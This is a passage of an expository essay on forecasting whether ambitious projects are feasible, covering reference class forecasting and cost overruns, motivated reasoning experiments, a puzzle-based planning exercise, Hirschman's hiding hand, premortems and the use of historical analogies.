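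*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, cites average cost overruns of 73% for information technology projects, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games.

Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and poor models can't explain this, because most errors go the same way. Poor data and models would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and the errors should shrink as methods improve. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, describes an appraisal of a rail project called the A-Train for a possible investor. It reports that forecasters had significantly overestimated demand in 53 of 62 comparable projects.

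Bias would explain this pattern, but the choice of projects could also produce some of it. Suppose a government receives ten honest cost estimates, some too high and some too low, and funds the three projects that look cheapest. It will tend to pick projects whose estimates were too low, and these will run over budget even though the estimators as a group were unbiased. We can't tell from the overrun figures how much of the problem comes from this selection effect.

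To correct such forecasts, Flyvbjerg developed reference class forecasting. The planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The bridge engineer could rank the county's last twenty bridges by how far they went over budget. Adding the tenth-lowest overrun to her own budget would give her roughly even odds of staying within the new total. To cut the risk of an overrun to about one in ten, she would add the eighteenth-lowest.

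According to figures from Flyvbjerg that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, planners need to add 40% to a rail project's budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 68% to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. The UK government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004 and later made it compulsory for new ones that it sponsors, and Denmark soon followed.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

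A planner may give a low estimate because she believes it, which Flyvbjerg calls optimism bias, or because she wants the project approved, which he calls strategic misrepresentation and describes as lying. He expects optimism bias to matter most where political pressure is low, and misrepresentation where projects compete for money.

There is good evidence that some forecasters are honestly too optimistic. The thesis students were not competing for a budget, and Kahneman and Tversky say that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it. Deliberate understatement is harder to establish, because a dishonest forecast looks the same as an honest one that was too hopeful. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study in which Batselier and Vanhoucke found no sign of optimism bias and concluded, without direct evidence, that misrepresentation must be to blame.

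An honest planner who sees that similar projects ran 40% over budget has a reason to raise her estimate, but a dishonest one who knows that the ministry will add 40% to whatever she submits has a reason to lower hers. She can write $714 million for a project she expects to cost $1 billion, and the ministry's correction will bring it back to $1 billion. Several studies in the Cantarelli review warn of this manipulation, although Flyvbjerg says that the outside view bypasses both honest and deliberate errors. The outside view protects against manipulation only if someone independent checks the first estimate too.

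Nor does an honest forecast have any effect if people ignore it. Kahneman's team had no reason to doubt Fox and went ahead anyway.

### Does reference class forecasting work?

Flyvbjerg writes that experiments have shown the method to be more accurate than conventional forecasting. In one of his examples, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, which is impossible. Other new students first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average expectation was 20% lower. They were less overconfident, but Buehler and colleagues' experiments show that less overconfident predictions aren't necessarily more accurate.

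Tests on real projects are more relevant, and most of those that Cantarelli and colleagues review favour the method. Bayram and Al-Jibouri applied it to 420 completed public buildings in Turkey and got better cost forecasts than the usual method had given. The advantage was clearest before the design was complete. Once detailed designs existed, other statistical methods did better. This is consistent with the outside view being most useful when planners know little about the project.

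Other tests are weaker than they look. Park found that forecasts were more accurate in the UK, where planners used reference classes, than in the US, where they used simulations, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues used data from 30 long bridges in China to correct the budget of the Hangzhou Bay Bridge, which brought it closer to the actual cost. But they tested only one bridge, and any upward correction helps when a project has gone over budget.

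Some results are unfavourable to the method. Fridgeirsson saw no urgent need for it in Iceland, where the road administration's forecasts were already fairly accurate. Themsen followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and concluded that the method had not improved its cost estimates. He thinks the people who apply the correction are part of the same political process as those who made the estimate. Lordan-Perret and colleagues found that traditional methods were sometimes better at estimating the cost of dismantling nine US nuclear power plants.

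Jenkins and colleagues examined whether using reference classes would have improved decisions about which dams to build, based on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and overall the projects would not have performed better economically. If every dam gets a similar correction, the good ones look worse along with the bad ones. Similarly, correcting the average for the thesis students did not improve the ranking.

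The method probably makes early budgets for ordinary construction more realistic. There is much less evidence outside engineering, where a 2017 review that Cantarelli and colleagues cite found no experimental and statistically validated research on how well it works.

### Critics of the bias explanation

Peter Love and colleagues dispute that bias is the main cause of overruns. They think complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting are better explanations. They point out that estimators can also be too pessimistic, and that big projects have teams of estimators who may correct one another's biases. The example of Kahneman's team gives little support to that last point, because its members all privately wrote down similar figures.

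They also argue that adding a percentage at the end corrects for overruns without finding their cause. This is true, and the cause matters a great deal to someone trying to prevent overruns. If a railway costs 40% more because the government added three stations halfway through, a better estimate of the original plan would not have helped much. A funder who only needs to know how much to set aside can use the 40% without knowing the cause, as long as governments keep adding stations at about the same rate.

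They also object that past results cover known risks but not true surprises. That seems too strong. The other curriculum teams presumably had unforeseen illnesses and quarrels, and the seven to ten years include the time these took. A reference class omits only the kinds of trouble that no past project met.

Cantarelli and colleagues consider the dispute far from settled. Most of the studies they read found optimism bias to be a plausible cause of overruns, but others found no sign of it or found pessimism. The team includes people from both sides, since Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg and Jeffrey Pinto has published with Love. Pinto, Love and Lavagnon Ika now argue that bias and ordinary error both contribute to overruns.

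### Which projects count as similar?

The difficulty of choosing a reference class is called the reference class problem. Fox thought of teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. If he had thought of textbooks by university professors, or of everything the ministry had commissioned, he might have given quite different figures.

Kahneman and Tversky use books to illustrate the trade-off between having more data and having closer comparisons. A publisher could compare a new novel with all hardback novels, which gives plenty of data but includes very different books. She could instead compare it with the author's other novels, which are more similar, but there may be only three of them.

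The fewer projects a class contains, the less reliable its average is. The rail overruns in Flyvbjerg's data have a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. If they were a random sample, the average of 64 such projects would typically be off by about 5 points, and the average of four by about 19. A narrower class is only worth using if its projects are similar enough that the smaller spread makes up for the smaller number. Servranckx and colleagues found this trade-off in a study of 52 projects. Matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but also less reliable, because it left few projects in each class.

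Critics of Flyvbjerg's figures think some of his project classes are too broad. "Information technology" covers projects so different that an average overrun may be badly wrong for any particular kind of project. Graham Winch questions whether to sort projects by industry and suggests measuring how unique each one is. A complex railway might then belong with a complex dam rather than a simple railway.

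Good data are hard to get even when the reference class is clear. Companies don't like to reveal their overruns to competitors, and some kinds of project, such as nuclear power plants, are too rare for reliable averages.

A planner who wants a project to go ahead can also reintroduce bias by picking the reference class with the smallest overruns and defending it as the most similar. Zarghami has proposed a formula for measuring similarity to limit this bias. A simpler safeguard would be to choose the class before anyone looks at the results, or to report the forecasts from several classes and see how much they differ.

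### Goals that nobody has reached

The outside view is weakest for a goal without precedent. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about one's own, but only for work broadly similar to past projects. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of forecasting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found, for which there are few, if any, relevant past results.

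Flyvbjerg replies that most projects are less new than they seem. A city's first tram is new to the city, but other cities have built trams. He accepts that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is unfamiliar.

Fusion power is a case of this kind, because nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest comparing it with other projects that were similarly new and complex. A fusion company could learn from this comparison that its budget is probably too low. But if the comparison includes only projects that people eventually built, the company can't use it to judge whether its plant will work. A planner who doubles the schedule to be safe still assumes that the plant will work.

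Of Fox's two figures, the 40% of teams that never finished is more useful for that question. A reference class for an unprecedented goal has to include abandoned attempts, which someone first has to find. Even then, planners will disagree about which failures are similar enough to count, as they do about aligning advanced AI.

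## What wanting an outcome does to judgement

Wanting a goal badly can lead a planner to choose an overly favourable reference class and still believe her forecast, unlike someone who lies by understating a cost.

### People need reasons for what they want to believe

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that wanting a conclusion affects which memories and rules of inference a person draws on, but that the person accepts the conclusion only if she can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Early social psychologists had given desire a larger role, assuming that people can believe things simply because they want to.

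Kunda gives the example of people who want to believe they will succeed academically. They may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they have reasons. They don't notice that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion, and would have remembered those things if they had wanted a different answer.

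People need to justify what they believe, which limits how far desire can sway them, and strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. Motivated reasoning seems to be most common when the evidence is ambiguous, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025). A bridge engineer can't persuade herself that a twenty-metre beam will span thirty metres, but she can persuade herself that the contractor will finish his other job early. Desire should therefore influence forecasts about a goal ten years away more than forecasts about next week's delivery, though this is an extrapolation, since much of the research concerns politics and health.

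Wanting an outcome could affect what people remember, what they look for or how they judge what they find, and the evidence is clearest for judgement. Hutmacher and colleagues report that the average effect on memory is small. People prefer to look for information that agrees with them, and one study found this even in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. But people also look for contrary information to rebut it, so an engineer who reads about failed bridges isn't necessarily being open-minded.

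### Bad news gets a longer check

Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. People hoping for green stared at the strip much longer before they accepted the result, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert in a passage that Decision Science News reprinted in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez's paper, *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), reports that people with the bad result were also more likely to repeat the test and rated it as less accurate.

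In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unfavourable. They could stop as soon as they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped after fewer cards than people who liked him.

Researchers may treat their own results the same way. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, say that scientists accept findings that confirm a hypothesis more or less at face value, but when a finding contradicts it, they look for flaws in the study and recode the variables before reconsidering the hypothesis.

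Besides spending more time on news they dislike, people can judge it by a different standard. Hutmacher and colleagues describe research in which people compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave. An engineer could similarly compare her own schedule with the county's worst delays and a rival's schedule with the ideal.

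### A test repeated only when it disappoints

Rechecking only unfavourable results can mislead even someone who reads every result correctly. Suppose a research director judges whether goals are feasible using pilot studies that are right 70% of the time. She accepts a favourable result, but after an unfavourable one she orders a second pilot and goes by that result instead.

For an infeasible goal, the first pilot is wrongly favourable 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases she orders a second pilot, which is also wrongly favourable 30% of the time. Her chance of concluding that the goal is feasible is therefore

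0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51

Her habit raises the chance of a false "feasible" from 30% to 51%. If she ordered up to five pilots and stopped at the first good result, the chance would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The same habit helps her with feasible goals, because she now recognises 91% of them instead of 70%. If half the goals she considers are feasible, she is right 70% of the time with or without the second pilot, but with it, more of her mistakes are infeasible goals she judges feasible. The habit does more harm when fewer goals are feasible. If only one in five is, the second pilot lowers her share of correct answers from 70% to about 57%.

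The director can reasonably order a second pilot, but she is wrong to disregard the first. If one pilot is favourable and an equally reliable one is unfavourable, they cancel out, and she should return to the view she held before either. A sceptic who accepted every bad result and double-checked only the good ones would make the opposite mistake and reject 51% of feasible goals. Either of them could avoid this by fixing the number of pilots in advance and counting all the results.

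The calculation assumes that the two pilots err independently. If the first pilot's design caused its result, an identical second pilot will probably produce the same result. The model fits better when the director asks a new consultant or changes the method, as people tend to do when they doubt a result.

### Two sides of one lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people's interests affect their forecasts when everyone has the same evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), they gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, they had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same file. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted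 the judge's award and was promised a bonus for coming within $5,000 of it.

In pairs that learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists predicted an award about $18,600 higher, on average, than the drivers did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In pairs that read the file first, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the motorcyclists and drivers couldn't have started out with different views of lawsuits. The difference between the two sets of pairs suggests that most of the bias arose while people were reading. Kunda describes a similar pattern in experiments by Philip Tetlock. People who expected to justify their judgements were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

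This doesn't prove that the students' wishes caused the gap. A student who expects to argue the motorcyclist's case may read the file looking for arguments to use, then remember mainly those when she predicts the award. A project leader who spends months preparing a funding proposal is in much the same position, whether her hopes or her preparation distort her forecast more.

### How far desire moves a probability

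Desire has less effect on forecasts when there is little evidence to interpret. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) and found that most of the support for a desirability bias came from one kind of task. In this task, people see a deck with some marked cards and predict whether the next card will be marked. People say "yes" more often when a marked card would win them money than when it would lose them money. The evidence from other tasks was much weaker, particularly when people gave probabilities.

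Windschitl and colleagues (2010) later proposed in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* that people in the card task judge the odds realistically but guess the outcome they want. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked has no reason to favour "yes" or "no", so she gives the answer she would like, though she may still think the chance is 50%. A funder who wants to limit wishful answers should therefore ask "how likely is it?" instead of "will it work?".

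In *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked American football fans to predict the winner of a single game and promised them either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Fans whose favourite team was playing were much more likely to pick it than neutral fans were, even when $50 was at stake, so they weren't just cheering. But fans may also know more about their own team's strengths, or have chosen the team because they thought it was good.

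These results fit Kunda's account fairly well. People can find plenty in a thick case file to justify the conclusion they want, but almost nothing in a deck with a known number of marked cards. Most hard technical goals are more like the case file. However, the size of the bias in the lawsuit can't be applied to other forecasts, and nobody has established how many percentage points a strong wish generally adds to a probability estimate.

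### The same pattern without any wishing

The oldest objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people may draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda says this was the most damaging criticism of the field in the 1970s, because it could explain the results of every study that claimed to show motivated reasoning.

It could account for the paper strip too. Suppose that one person in twenty has the deficiency and that the strip is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Among 1,000 people, the strip gives a bad result to 45 of the 50 who have the deficiency and to 95 of the 950 who don't. Someone with a bad result therefore has about a 32% chance (45 in 140) of having the deficiency, while someone with a good result has a more than 99% chance of being healthy. Even a person with no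 preference about the result has reason to repeat the test only after a bad one.

People also scrutinise arguments more closely when the arguments merely conflict with their beliefs (Edwards and Smith, 1996). Some philosophers think this is reasonable because an argument against a carefully formed view is more likely than usual to contain a flaw. Hutmacher and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only if the person gathered her earlier evidence fairly. If she chose her sources because she liked their conclusions, she can't treat her present view as a neutral starting point.

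Hutmacher and colleagues accept that the basic effect has appeared in many studies, but they set strict conditions for attributing it to desire. Researchers have to separate what people want from what they already believe. They should also establish what an unbiased answer would be, which is hard if people are only rating an argument from weak to strong. They need to say which standard of rationality they are using, because no experiment can settle whether people ought to treat unwelcome evidence more critically.

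A 2024 study by Jared Celniker and Ditto comes closer to meeting these conditions than most. The researchers asked people whether they believed a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, some without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased the ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues call the 2024 study a first step, since people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

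That problem is at least as bad for technical goals. Suppose the engineers at a fusion company think fusion power is close, while engineers elsewhere doubt it. Working there may have made them more hopeful, but people who were already hopeful were more likely to apply for the job. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show that either believes what it wants to be true. The lawsuit experiment avoids this problem because the participants didn't choose their sides.

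Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised a different objection in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events* (2011). Many studies ask people to compare their own risk with the average person's, and treat it as a sign of bias if most say "below average". Suppose 5 of 100 project teams will have a serious accident, and every team knows whether it will be one of them. The average risk is 5%. The 95 safe teams are correct to say that their risk is slightly below average, and might answer −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The other five are certain to have an accident, but the highest answer they can give is +3. The mean is then (−95 + 15)/100, or −0.8, which looks like optimism although every team is right.

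Other researchers had found that people change their estimates of a risk more after good news than after bad news. Critics have argued that this, too, may be an artefact of the experiments. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry survived further tests, and Hutmacher and colleagues leave the dispute open. Neither argument explains away the missed dates of Buehler and colleagues' thesis students. But wishful thinking may not have caused those delays, since people also leave past delays out of their plans for other reasons.

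### Assumptions adopted because the plan needs them

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, has watched people talk themselves into a plan. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes an exercise he based on the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around in it, but Arnold asked people to write down a complete solution before their first move and to give each step a probability.

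He tried this with three junior AI alignment researchers. Each studied a level and decided that it looked impossible unless a certain doubtful assumption was true. Each rated that assumption about 70% likely, tried the plan and failed. They then chose another doubtful assumption, again gave it about 70%, and failed again. All nine of their predictions were wrong, and only one researcher lowered the estimate, to 60% on a later attempt.

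If nine independent predictions each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of getting all nine wrong would be 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. The actual predictions weren't independent, since three people made them about the same kind of puzzle. If we count only each person's first attempt, the chance of three failures is 2.7%, which still suggests overconfidence.

The planners' reasoning wasn't as silly as it sounds, because someone designed the puzzle to have a solution. If every solution really does require a certain assumption, the assumption must be true. Suppose a player would normally give it a 20% chance. If it is false, the level must have a solution that she hasn't thought of, and she believes there is only an 11% chance that such a solution would exist. Once she takes into account that the level can be solved, the assumption becomes

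0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.11) ≈ 0.69

or about 70% likely. Her mistake would be the 11%. If levels usually have solutions that players overlook, and the right figure is 90%, the answer is only about 22%.

A planner working on an unsolved technical problem can't use this argument, because nobody has guaranteed that the problem has a solution within her budget. Needing the assumption isn't evidence that it is true, so its probability should stay at 20%. If it is her only chance of success, she could still reasonably plan as though it were true, as long as she doesn't tell her funders that the plan has a 70% chance of working.

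A later group did better. It included more experienced people, and several were more pessimistic. One of them solved the level on the first try, and another expected to fail and did. A third made three attempts, gave each about a 50% chance of success, and was surprised each time by the kind of mistake that came up.

Arnold points out that puzzles are more counterintuitive than real problems but also clearer, and that players know when they have finished. He had no comparison group of people who didn't care about the result. The players may have wanted the plan to work, or may just have failed to imagine other solutions. Dmitry Vaintrob, who criticised related posts, thinks the obvious lesson is to avoid having to solve a complicated game in one shot, rather than to practise doing so.

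### Can overrating a goal be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people sometimes achieve more because they misjudge how hard a project will be. In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), he argued that planners underestimate future difficulties but also underestimate their own ability to solve them. If they saw only the difficulties, they would never start. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, which relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, and the managers found other supplies.

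But a paper mill that finds new bamboo may still not have repaid its investors. Suppose the town's bridge is forecast to cost $10 million and bring $12 million in benefits, but ends up costing $14 million. If the engineers' ingenuity also raises the benefits to $16 million, the town gains $2 million from a bridge it would have turned down had it known the true cost. If the benefits stay at $12 million, it loses $2 million.

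In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), Bent Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested how often ingenuity makes up for the error, using data on 2,062 projects such as dams, railways and bridges. They counted a project in Hirschman's favour if its benefits exceeded the forecast by a larger percentage than its costs did. Only 22% of the projects passed. In the other 78%, the planners had been too hopeful and ingenuity had not made up for it.

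Flyvbjerg's test is strict enough that the bridge would count against Hirschman if it cost 40% more than planned and its benefits rose by 25% to $15 million, even though it would still be worth building. Lavagnon Ika (2018) objects in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* that the test misrepresents Hirschman, who was interested in how people solve problems and in a project's wider effects, which cost and benefit forecasts don't capture. The paper mill's managers, for example, may have learned things that were useful elsewhere. Such effects are hard to measure, though, so a project's supporters can easily claim them afterwards.

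The figures show that relying on ignorance as a general policy is risky. Hirschman had studied only eleven projects, and a collection of finished projects leaves out people who underestimated a difficulty and gave up.

Confidence can help people persist once they have started, and Hutmacher and colleagues cite economists who make this argument. They also note that believing in her own talent may keep an athlete training, but doesn't help her if she does badly in every competition. People don't need to overestimate their chances in order to start, because an unlikely goal can be worth attempting even at its true odds.

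### Arguing against one's own plan

Telling people to be objective doesn't help much. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder. Those told to be as fair and unbiased as possible were no less biased than those given no such instruction. The bias largely disappeared among people told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The engineer could ask whether she would have believed the supplier after a single phone call if he had warned of a delay instead of promising early delivery.

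In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff returned to the motorcycle lawsuit to look for a remedy. Having the students list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Warning students about the bias made them expect it from the other side but didn't make their own predictions less biased. Writing an essay that argued the opponent's case didn't help either. The students may have found it easy to write such an essay persuasively without believing it, whereas a list of weaknesses had to be about their own chances.

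Planning may be harder to correct. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to describe pessimistic scenarios for a task before predicting when they would finish it. This had little effect on the predictions. People thought the scenarios implausible and set them aside. This agrees with the thesis study, in which the students' best guesses were much closer to their best case than to their worst.

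Asking for too many objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Thinking of two made the actual outcome seem less inevitable. People asked for ten found the task difficult, and the outcome then seemed more inevitable than before. A team that struggles to fill a long list of risks might similarly conclude that its plan is safe.

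In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein recommends an exercise for teams. Before a project starts, the leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed completely. Each person privately writes down why it failed, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. Because the leader has asked for reasons, people with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal.

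Klein says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He bases this on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they examined people's explanations without checking whether they were correct. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later tested the premortem itself with 178 people who read a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Nobody then carried out the plan, so we don't know whether the less confident readers judged it more accurately.

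## How a single comparison shifts a forecast

Supporters of a project often argue by analogy to a single success. For example, they might say their town can build a bridge in one summer because another town built a similar one that quickly. Such an analogy can make a goal look feasible before anyone has estimated how long the work will take or looked for a reference class of similar projects.

### How an analogy supports a forecast

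*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) describes the inference in three steps: a past situation led to some outcome, today's situation is similar, and therefore it will lead to a similar outcome. When people argue about feasibility, the outcome they carry over is that somebody achieved the goal.

Any two situations are similar in some way, so the argument depends on which similarities count. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an answer in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She calls the known case the base and the new case the target, and she separates attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planets revolve around the sun). Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system ignores the attributes and keeps the relations, concluding that electrons revolve around the nucleus but not that the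 nucleus is yellow.

People don't carry over every relation when they draw an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people who compare an atom to the solar system carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner argues that this is because mass belongs to a connected system of relations. If the planets were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around them. Temperature has no part in that system. Gentner calls the preference for connected relations systematicity. A comparison based only on attributes, such as that between a sunflower and the sun, is a "mere appearance" match and explains very little.

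Suppose our town is replacing its bridge, and the next town upstream replaced one of the same design, over the same river, in ten weeks. It finished that quickly because its contractor had three cranes and ran two shifts a day. Our town has one crane and one shift, so it has no reason to expect to finish in ten weeks, even with the same design.

Structure-mapping describes how people interpret an analogy, but even a well-connected analogy can lead to a false conclusion. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, says people have to evaluate the inferences afterwards, for instance by checking that they don't contradict what they already know about the target.

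### Which past case comes to mind

People tend to remember cases that look like the present one. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino, who gave people scenarios that matched the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to think of a persuasive analogy. 70% of people used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when there was little surface resemblance.

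The study was a reply to critics who thought earlier memory experiments were too artificial. In people's favour, Gentner notes that experts are better at recalling cases that work the same way but look different, and that in ordinary life things that look alike often do work alike. The second point is probably less reassuring for a new technology, because nobody has had the chance to learn which resemblances matter.

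People may also stop looking once they find a comparison they like. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved in Eastport, Maine. Officials thought Milford Haven in the United Kingdom was the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. One spill isn't enough to tell how dangerous the site was, but the earlier record was still too short to establish that it was safe. Green and Armstrong suspect that people search until they find an analogy that supports their forecast, which would be another case of examining welcome evidence less strictly.

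### Reminders of famous events

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich had people read about an invented international crisis and recommend what to do. The description contained irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or the Vietnam War, and these details changed what people recommended.

This is plainly a bias, like the effect of the wheel of fortune. But it is a bias in recommendations, and it may not extend to forecasts. Someone reminded of the 1930s might think a country ought to intervene without thinking that intervention is more likely to succeed.

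Ghilani and colleagues asked participants to forecast a real situation, the future of Iran's nuclear programme. Participants first read a text that blamed the Second World War either on the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or on the appeasement of Germany at Munich in 1938. They then read a made-up newspaper article about the nuclear deal with Iran, which described the American stance as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Finally, they estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for civilian purposes, to use it for military ones or to abandon it. If the historical comparison influenced them, they should have been more pessimistic when the United States seemed to be repeating the mistake they had just read about.

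The researchers scored forecasts from −100 to +100, with higher scores for more hopeful ones. Among 132 mostly Belgian students, the group means averaged −11.9 when the American stance matched the mistake and −0.2 when it didn't. But when they repeated the experiment with 392 people in Britain, the averages were nearly equal, at 14.4 and 14.2. Across all four experiments, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, though it was 0.24 for people who knew relatively little about the situation. Numeric anchors have an average effect of about 0.8, but the tasks differ too much for more than a rough comparison.

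If knowing less about a subject makes people rely more on comparisons, an analogy should influence a politician who funds a fusion reactor more than the physicists who design it. This is a guess, since all four experiments were about foreign policy.

Analogies have a clearer effect on whether people approve of a decision. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, who read about a president making a foreign policy decision. People were 7.4 percentage points more likely to think the president had chosen the best strategy when he justified it with a historical analogy than when he used no analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked just as well, so part of the effect may come from hearing any sensible reason.

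### One comparison or several

A single past case can mislead, so the obvious remedy is to look at more. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this on private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange. The investors forecast a project's return and then compared the project with several past ones. A reference class of past projects was a better guide than a few analogies the investor knew well.

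Green and Armstrong tested a more formal procedure on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts so that people wouldn't recognise them. Experts chose the outcome they expected from a list of three to six. Some used only their judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted how each resembled the conflict and differed from it, rated the similarity from 0 to 10, and picked out the listed outcome closest to how that case had ended. The researchers used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

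| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | – |
| Unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Listed analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Listed one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Listed two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Listed two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

The version that Green and Armstrong published in 2007 gives the same main results: 32%, 46% and 60%. Experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any were correct in 34% of their forecasts, so having a single analogy improved accuracy only slightly.

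The procedure used only the highest-rated case, so the advantage of listing several cases didn't come from their errors canceling out. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases, accuracy was only 39 or 40%. A longer list may help because it is more likely to contain a close match, or it may just be a sign that the expert knows the subject well. It's unclear which explanation is right, because Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random and couldn't control how many cases each one remembered.

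The test also covered only eight conflicts. The procedure did better than unaided experts in seven of them, but in the nurses' dispute it was right only 57% of the time, compared with 73% for unaided experts. If the procedure made no difference, chance would produce an overall advantage this large about once in 25 tries.

In Green (2021), *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, the most accurate forecasts came from students who acted out the roles of the parties. Role-playing is useful for predicting a strike, but forecasters can't use it to predict how a new alloy will behave.

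### A test on a space mission

These experiments mostly concern wars, pay disputes and investments. Only one, reported by Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, is about whether a technical project would achieve its aims. Business students read a disguised description of a real European mission to another planet. They predicted what share of its scientific objectives the mission would achieve, choosing from five ranges, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

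Of 53 students using unaided judgement, 22.6% chose the right range. Two days later, 45 of them answered again after listing and rating similar cases, and 27.3% were right. Five days after that, they met in eight groups, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast, and a reported 57.1% of the groups were right.

Listing analogies made almost no difference here, since about a dozen students were right both times. The groups did better, but 57% of eight groups is only four or five. By then the students were answering the same question for the third time, with two hours to discuss it and internet access. Because nobody gave them a particular comparison to start from, the study can't show whether hearing about one famous success makes people overrate a mission's chances.

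### Does this deserve the name anchoring?

Psychologists use "anchoring" for more than numbers. In the abstract of *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo write that the inside view "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". Blair and colleagues write that analogies anchor people's view of current events to past ones. But the shared word doesn't show that numbers, plans and analogies affect judgment through the same process.

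Like a number, a comparison can come early, before anyone has studied the goal, and people may then correct for it too little. Some comparisons also contain a number. A councillor who says that the other town needed ten weeks has given the engineer a numeric anchor along with the analogy. When a comparison contains no number, its effect is hard to measure. The anchoring index can't be calculated for comparisons to the Second World War and the Vietnam War, for example, because there is no numerical distance between them.

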